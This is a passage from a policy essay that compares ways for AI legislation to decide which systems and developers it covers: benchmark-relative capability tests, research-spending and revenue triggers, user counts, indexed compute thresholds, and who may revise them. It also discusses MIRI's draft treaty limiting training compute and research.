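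The rate of progress also affects how many systems a relative rule covers. Brundage and colleagues note that very few systems might remain in scope if general scores stopped rising, so their definition has to be adjustable. In the example, if the best score rose only from 80 to 82 during 2027, a model in January 2028 would need more than 80 to qualify, which means only models less than two points behind the leader would be covered.

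An authority can make a moving standard predictable by publishing a reference list on fixed dates. The list would name the comparison models and their scores, along with the version of each test, the harness, the number of attempts and how cheating is treated. Each edition could take effect six months after publication. Companies would then argue about a known number, and a correction like the one to FrontierMath would change the law only through the next edition.

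Publishing the test questions would be unwise, because developers could train on them. But keeping them secret makes it harder for a company to challenge a score, and Epoch AI's corrections show that these challenges would sometimes succeed. A court-appointed expert or a second laboratory could check disputed questions confidentially.

### Capability under the five tests

The wordings differ enough that a judgement on capability triggers as a group would be misleading.

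| Wording | Known in advance | Open to outside checks | Hard to evade | Fair notice | Affordable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within a year of the best | By forecast | Yes, once released | Moderately | With a reference list | Fairly |
| Specific dangers | By forecast | With expert testers | Only with independent tests | If the law defines the increase | No |
| Length of unsupervised action | Yes | From logs | No, if operators can divide tasks | If the law defines an action | Yes |
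| Superintelligence, in the Sanders-Casar bill | Hardly | Partly, through more specific abilities | Unknown | No | Unknown |

Outsiders can check a released model against a capability trigger more easily than against a compute threshold. Anyone with an account can test the model's abilities, but the public learned how little compute most of Anthropic's 2026 models had used only because the company chose to disclose it. This advantage disappears for models that a company keeps for internal use, because outside evaluators need the company's permission or a legal right of access to test them.

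A developer can use a new training method to get a model below a compute threshold without making it less useful. To get below a capability threshold, the developer has to either sell a weaker product or conceal the product's abilities from evaluators while advertising them to customers. Such concealment is difficult for a general assistant and rather easier for a model with one dangerous skill.

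The largest obstacle is a shortage of evaluators. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised organisations and government institutes employ only a few hundred people to evaluate frontier AI. If there were 300, and if analysts are right that more than 200 models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2030, there would be fewer than 1.5 evaluators per model. A duty to test every model above 10^24 operations would cover far more models than that. Most would have to be tested automatically, and experts would evaluate only those with high or suspicious results. Brundage and colleagues also suggest letting technically competent regulators grant quick exemptions, so that a harmless system with one surprising score does not have to wait for a full assessment.

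## The developer as the legal test, and who may change the criteria

A law can avoid measuring models by applying to companies based on their revenue or research spending. Companies already record these figures in their accounts, and the figures do not depend on whether a company gets its results from large training runs, distillation or many models working together. SB 53 uses revenue only to identify the largest developers among those its compute threshold already covers. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, proposes making the company itself the main trigger for regulation.

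### Regulating the company

Their sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Only spending on models meant to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks counts, so a carmaker could probably spend $2 billion on self-driving software without being covered. A laboratory can tell from its budget that the law will apply, often before it starts training a model.

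Ball and Ramakrishnan take the idea from finance. American law regulates medicines mainly as products, because a pill rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. But it regulates banks and insurers largely as companies, because a failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe product risky. They think AI is closer to banking, because people keep finding new ways to get around a released model's safeguards. Its safety therefore depends on how well the developer monitors and repairs it.

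A law that applies to the company can require it to manage dangers that do not come from any one model. A spy might steal a training method, or an employee might sabotage the systems that a laboratory relies on for safety. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a company with two models, a capable agent that has no knowledge of how to make pathogens and a much weaker model that has this knowledge. Each might look acceptable alone, but the two would be dangerous together.

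Such a law also doesn't need to define what counts as a new model, which is difficult when companies constantly adjust and recombine old ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a company could report regularly on any major new abilities it has found, and whenever it makes a decision likely to add a lot of capability or risk. Officials also wouldn't have to decide how to count a model whose efficient design came from a much larger one.

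Research spending can be hard to determine, though. A listed company's audited accounts show its revenue and usually its total research spending, but not how much it spent on general AI research. Suppose a company spends $1.6 billion on chips that it uses both for research and for serving customers. The law applies if the company assigns 65% of that cost to research ($1.04 billion), but not if it assigns 60% ($960 million).

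Companies might also split the spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat companies under common control as one, and that evasion would be obvious among so few firms (they counted five to ten at the American frontier in 2025). Their reply deals with subsidiaries better than with shared chips, for which the law would need an accounting rule.

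### Four families of thresholds

Three weeks before the Carnegie paper, California's advisers had taken a less favourable view of company size as a test in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). Governor Newsom had asked for their advice in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. The report divides possible thresholds into four families and compares them by when a figure becomes known, how easy it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. The table applies this scheme, with research spending added to the first row.

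| Family | What it measures | When the figure is known | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Employees, revenue or research spending | Before training, from accounts and budgets | Auditors |
| Cost | Training compute, money, data or energy | Before training, as an estimate | Data centre operators for compute; often nobody for data |
| Model | Results on benchmarks and tests for dangerous abilities | After training | Outside testers, if they have access |
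| Impact | Number of users and what they use the model for | After release | Whoever holds usage records, which may not exist for open models |

Bommasani and colleagues recommend choosing criteria to suit the law's purpose: staff numbers or revenue to protect start-ups, test results to address misuse, and impact to address disruption to society. Like Heim and Koessler, they would use training compute only as a first filter.

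They consider generic developer-level thresholds "generally undesirable" for AI at present. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI may look small by ordinary measures such as staff numbers, while a huge company in another industry may only be experimenting with AI. DeepSeek showed that a small company can build an influential and potentially risky model.

The warning is about customary business measures that ignore how the AI industry works, so it doesn't reject Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach outright. A threshold based on spending on general AI would exclude a huge company that is only experimenting with it. But the threshold would still miss a small developer whose capable model cost little to build, which is the harder part of the objection to answer.

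Bommasani and colleagues also warn against letting companies decide for themselves whether a law covers them. An earlier New York AI rule allowed this, and widespread "null compliance" followed. Revenue has an advantage over training compute here because an outside auditor has usually checked it.

### Four difficult cases

A developer trigger most easily handles a small model from a large laboratory. OpenAI's o1-mini beat many frontier models at programming and mathematics in 2024, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it was almost certainly too small for SB 1047 to cover. Under their approach, the model's size would not matter, because the law would apply to OpenAI itself.

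They also mention a hybrid in which one model above 10^26 operations brings all of its developer's risky activities under the law. This would close much of the gap that Anthropic's disclosure revealed in SB 53. If at least one Claude model passed 10^26, the duties would extend to Anthropic's other models, and the Legislature would not have to change the threshold. The hybrid would not cover a company whose models all stay below the threshold.

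A low-cost distiller would fall below a $1 billion spending threshold. At Heim and Koessler's optimistic chip price, a run of 4 × 10^24 operations, roughly what one of DeepSeek's reasoning models may have needed, costs about $2.8 million. A company could repeat it 350 times before it had spent $1 billion. Salaries and failed experiments would add to the total, but a small team would still spend far less than that. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to many developers behind the frontier, and say that they have no "very good answer" to this. Lowering the threshold to $10 million would cover some distillers, but also a great many harmless software companies.

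Congress is considering a lower spending threshold, but it is still far too high to cover this case. According to PolicyRisk, H.R. 9925 defines a large frontier developer as a company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months. The spending requirement averages about $333 million a year, a third of Ball and Ramakrishnan's figure.

An integrator, which builds a product from other firms' models, can be very large and still fall outside rules that apply to developers. The Carnegie sample statute counts money spent to "develop or train" models. A company could spend $2 billion renting other firms' models and writing the software that connects them, and none of it would clearly count. The gap is clearer in the Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft. According to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal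 AI Governance Framework*, the draft defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model.

If legislators counted spending on AI systems as well as models, the law would also cover banks that merely use a lot of AI. Counting only what a company spends on systems it sells would be better. A spending threshold would still not cover someone like Johan Land, whose puzzle-solving system cost a few thousand dollars to run.

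A revenue test would exempt an emulation start-up while it scanned a brain and got the emulation to work, because it would have nothing to sell yet. A test based on research spending would work much better. At the recent cost of about $100 per neuron, the company's spending would pass $1 billion after it had mapped ten million neurons, about one in 8,600 of those in a human brain.

The wording could still exempt the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan's statute refers to models developed on "extensive, diverse datasets", which describes one person's brain poorly. The federal draft, the U.S. House's *The Great American AI Act* (2026), fits even less well because it defines an AI model as parameter values "calculated through a machine learning process on training data". The draft also adds a revenue condition for every frontier developer, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*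 notes as a change from state law. An ordinary laboratory that had raised billions from investors but sold nothing would therefore also be exempt.

### Counting users

Impact measures are based on how many people or businesses depend on a model. The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the AI Act lets the Commission consider user numbers when it designates a model. Ball's draft statute sets a threshold of 25 million monthly users in the United States, averaged over twelve months. The count combines similar products and companies under common control.

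User numbers are a good guide to some kinds of harm. If hundreds of millions of people and thousands of businesses use one system, a fault or a successful attack could disrupt all of them, even if the model could never help anyone make a weapon. This risk doesn't depend on how the system was built. Bommasani and colleagues add that the type of use matters, since a model that screens job applicants affects people's lives more than one that suggests recipes.

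Averaging makes the count steadier but slower to reflect growth. Suppose a new product gains 5 million American users every month. It has 25 million in its fifth month, but its twelve-month average does not pass 25 million until the eleventh, when it has 55 million. The delay is reasonable for rules on reliability but much less so for rules against theft or misuse.

User counts can't help before release. One of the two OpenAI models involved in the attack on Hugging Face had no public users because OpenAI had not released it. Ball's draft also misses people who download an open model and run it at home, because it counts only those who log in to the developer's system or send it requests through other software. An authority should therefore use impact to add duties to popular systems, and use another criterion to decide which systems need testing before release.

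### Who changes the number

All of these criteria go out of date, some faster than others. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a company-based trigger to need fewer changes than a model-based one, because the group of leading companies changes more slowly than their models and is easier for legislators to follow. Bommasani and colleagues want a way to replace the metric as well as the threshold value. The main options for changing the criteria differ in who decides.

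| Method | Example | Who decides | Likely speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number in a statute | The 10^26 line in California, New York and Illinois | The legislature | Slow |
| Yearly recommendation | California's Department of Technology | The legislature, with advice | Slow, but on a timetable |
| Delegated amendment | The EU's 10^25 line | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Months |
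| Designation | EU models below 10^25 | The Commission, for one model at a time | Months for each model |
| Automatic indexing | A formula written into the law | Nobody, once the law has passed | Immediate, on a known date |
| Treaty body | MIRI's draft agreement | Its director, then the United States and China | Immediate, for 30 days |

Some American bills mix these methods. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes one that would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition to replace the threshold of 10^26 operations. The new definition would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. This would keep Congress in control, but Congress could leave an outdated threshold in place by doing nothing.

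Another bill would set a general standard and leave experts to measure whether models meet it. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* explains that the bill would cover a model, "or system combining models", that performs well on tasks posing serious risks to national security, the economy or public safety. A board at the National Institute of Standards and Technology would develop the tests and periodically reassess them. The board could respond quickly to a new technique, but whoever chooses the tests and pass marks would in practice decide which companies the law covers.

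The industry could also write the rules under an agency's supervision. Lawfare describes a self-regulatory organisation for AI, an idea under consideration inside the executive branch. The organisation's rules would bind every frontier developer with the force of law, and a developer could appeal to the supervising agency and then to a federal court. Such a body would know the technology well, but its largest members might choose criteria that suit them. Lawfare suggests guarding against this by carefully designing the body's governance and the agency's power over it.

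Automatic indexing looks like the neutral option because nobody has to decide anything. If T is the starting threshold and g the yearly factor, the threshold after n years is:

T × g^n

The law has to set g, which raises the same conflict as updating the EU's threshold. If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, keeping the threshold tied to that ability requires g = 1/3. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, keeping the threshold level with them requires g = 5. Starting from 10^26, the threshold after two years would be 1.1 × 10^25 with g = 1/3 and 2.5 × 10^27 with g = 5, which is 225 times higher.

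Proposals for international institutions differ on whether the compute threshold may need to rise or fall. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects it to rise over time so that it affects only a few frontier systems. He assumes that ability will keep depending on ever larger training runs, and says that his scenarios would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly. MIRI's researchers worry more about what people will be able to do with little compute, so they want to be able to lower the threshold.

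A formula also needs trustworthy data, and companies keep their training compute secret. A spending threshold is easier to index because governments already publish inflation figures. However, adjusting for inflation would not show how much ability a dollar buys.

### A treaty that also controls research

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades. They work at MIRI, which believes that building a superhuman AI with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

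The draft prohibits any training run above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and any further training of an existing model above 10^23. Runs above 10^22 need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a monitored facility. The two kinds of limit support each other, as the rated speed of an H100 (990 trillion operations per second) shows:

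10^22 ÷ (16 × 9.9 × 10^14) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or about a week

Someone with a small unmonitored cluster could easily exceed the lower threshold, but at the same rate would need two years to reach the prohibited level of 10^24.

Because better methods would weaken these limits, the treaty would restrict research that makes general AI much more capable or cheaper to train. It would also restrict work on more efficient AI chips and on training spread over many sites, which would be harder to monitor. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

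Monitored runs could use only techniques on an approved list. This is the opposite of a technology-neutral rule, but it works well for unforeseen inventions because a new technique is forbidden until someone approves it. The drawback is that it also delays useful and harmless techniques.

The treaty's general ban is much more technology-neutral than its compute limits. The ban forbids developing superintelligence "by any means", and the treaty's definition of AI does not mention training. The compute limits, however, apply only to a process that optimises an AI's parameters, so an emulation made by scanning a brain could avoid most of them. Scher and colleagues allow for later restrictions on other approaches, possibly including connectomics and hand-written AI.

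The draft does little about reasoning at run time. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that using existing models did not obviously bring superintelligence much closer, and they expected controls on use to be more invasive than controls on training. They also conceded that reasoning models might be an early sign that their approach relies too heavily on training compute.

Controls on research raise problems that a reporting threshold does not. The draft would ban publishing or teaching prohibited work. To enforce the ban, inspectors could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think enforcement is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Their main American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes some nuclear information secret from the moment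 anyone creates it, even in private industry. The Supreme Court has never decided whether that is compatible with free speech, because the government dropped a 1979 case that might have settled the question. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" and defend it only because they consider the alternative worse.

The treaty's technical body could change its criteria faster than any legislature. If delay would create a security risk, the body's director could immediately alter the compute limits, the permitted cluster size or the boundaries of restricted research. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, approved it, and either country could block approval.

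MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds that the technical body could test new models to update the limits, and that the test details would stay secret by default. Fundamental amendments would need consensus on the Council, and a conference would review the treaty every three years.

### Speed against accountability

Setting a threshold too high is a more urgent mistake than setting it too low, so officials mainly need a quick way to lower it. A legislature could borrow the treaty's temporary power for reporting duties alone, which cost little and are easy to reverse. An agency could lower the threshold immediately for, say, six months, and the change would lapse unless the agency confirmed it through the ordinary procedure. The same power would be much more dangerous if officials could use it to end a training run or a line of research.

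A number in a statute or a published formula is the best way to give companies fair notice, because they can plan around either. An agency can give nearly as much notice if it announces changes on fixed dates and applies expensive new duties only to training runs that begin afterwards. Designation gives the least warning, although the company does receive a decision with reasons.

Those reasons also make designation the easiest method for a court to review. Judges can ask whether officials examined the evidence about a particular model and applied the criteria in the law. If a legislature chose the number, judges can usually ask only whether the law is constitutional. MIRI's treaty would be the hardest to challenge because its dispute procedure is for governments, with the Council as a possible arbitrator. A company would have to sue in its own country over a limit that might rest on secret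 test results.

Changes to the criteria have the most democratic authority when elected representatives vote on each one, as Paul Ohm wanted for surveillance law, but the legislature may never hold the vote. It can keep most of its control by setting a range, such as 10^24 to 10^26 operations, and letting an agency adjust the threshold within it. Replacing compute with another measure is a larger decision, because the law could then cover entirely different companies. The legislature should vote on that, or at least list the permitted alternatives in advance, as the EU did in Annex XIII.
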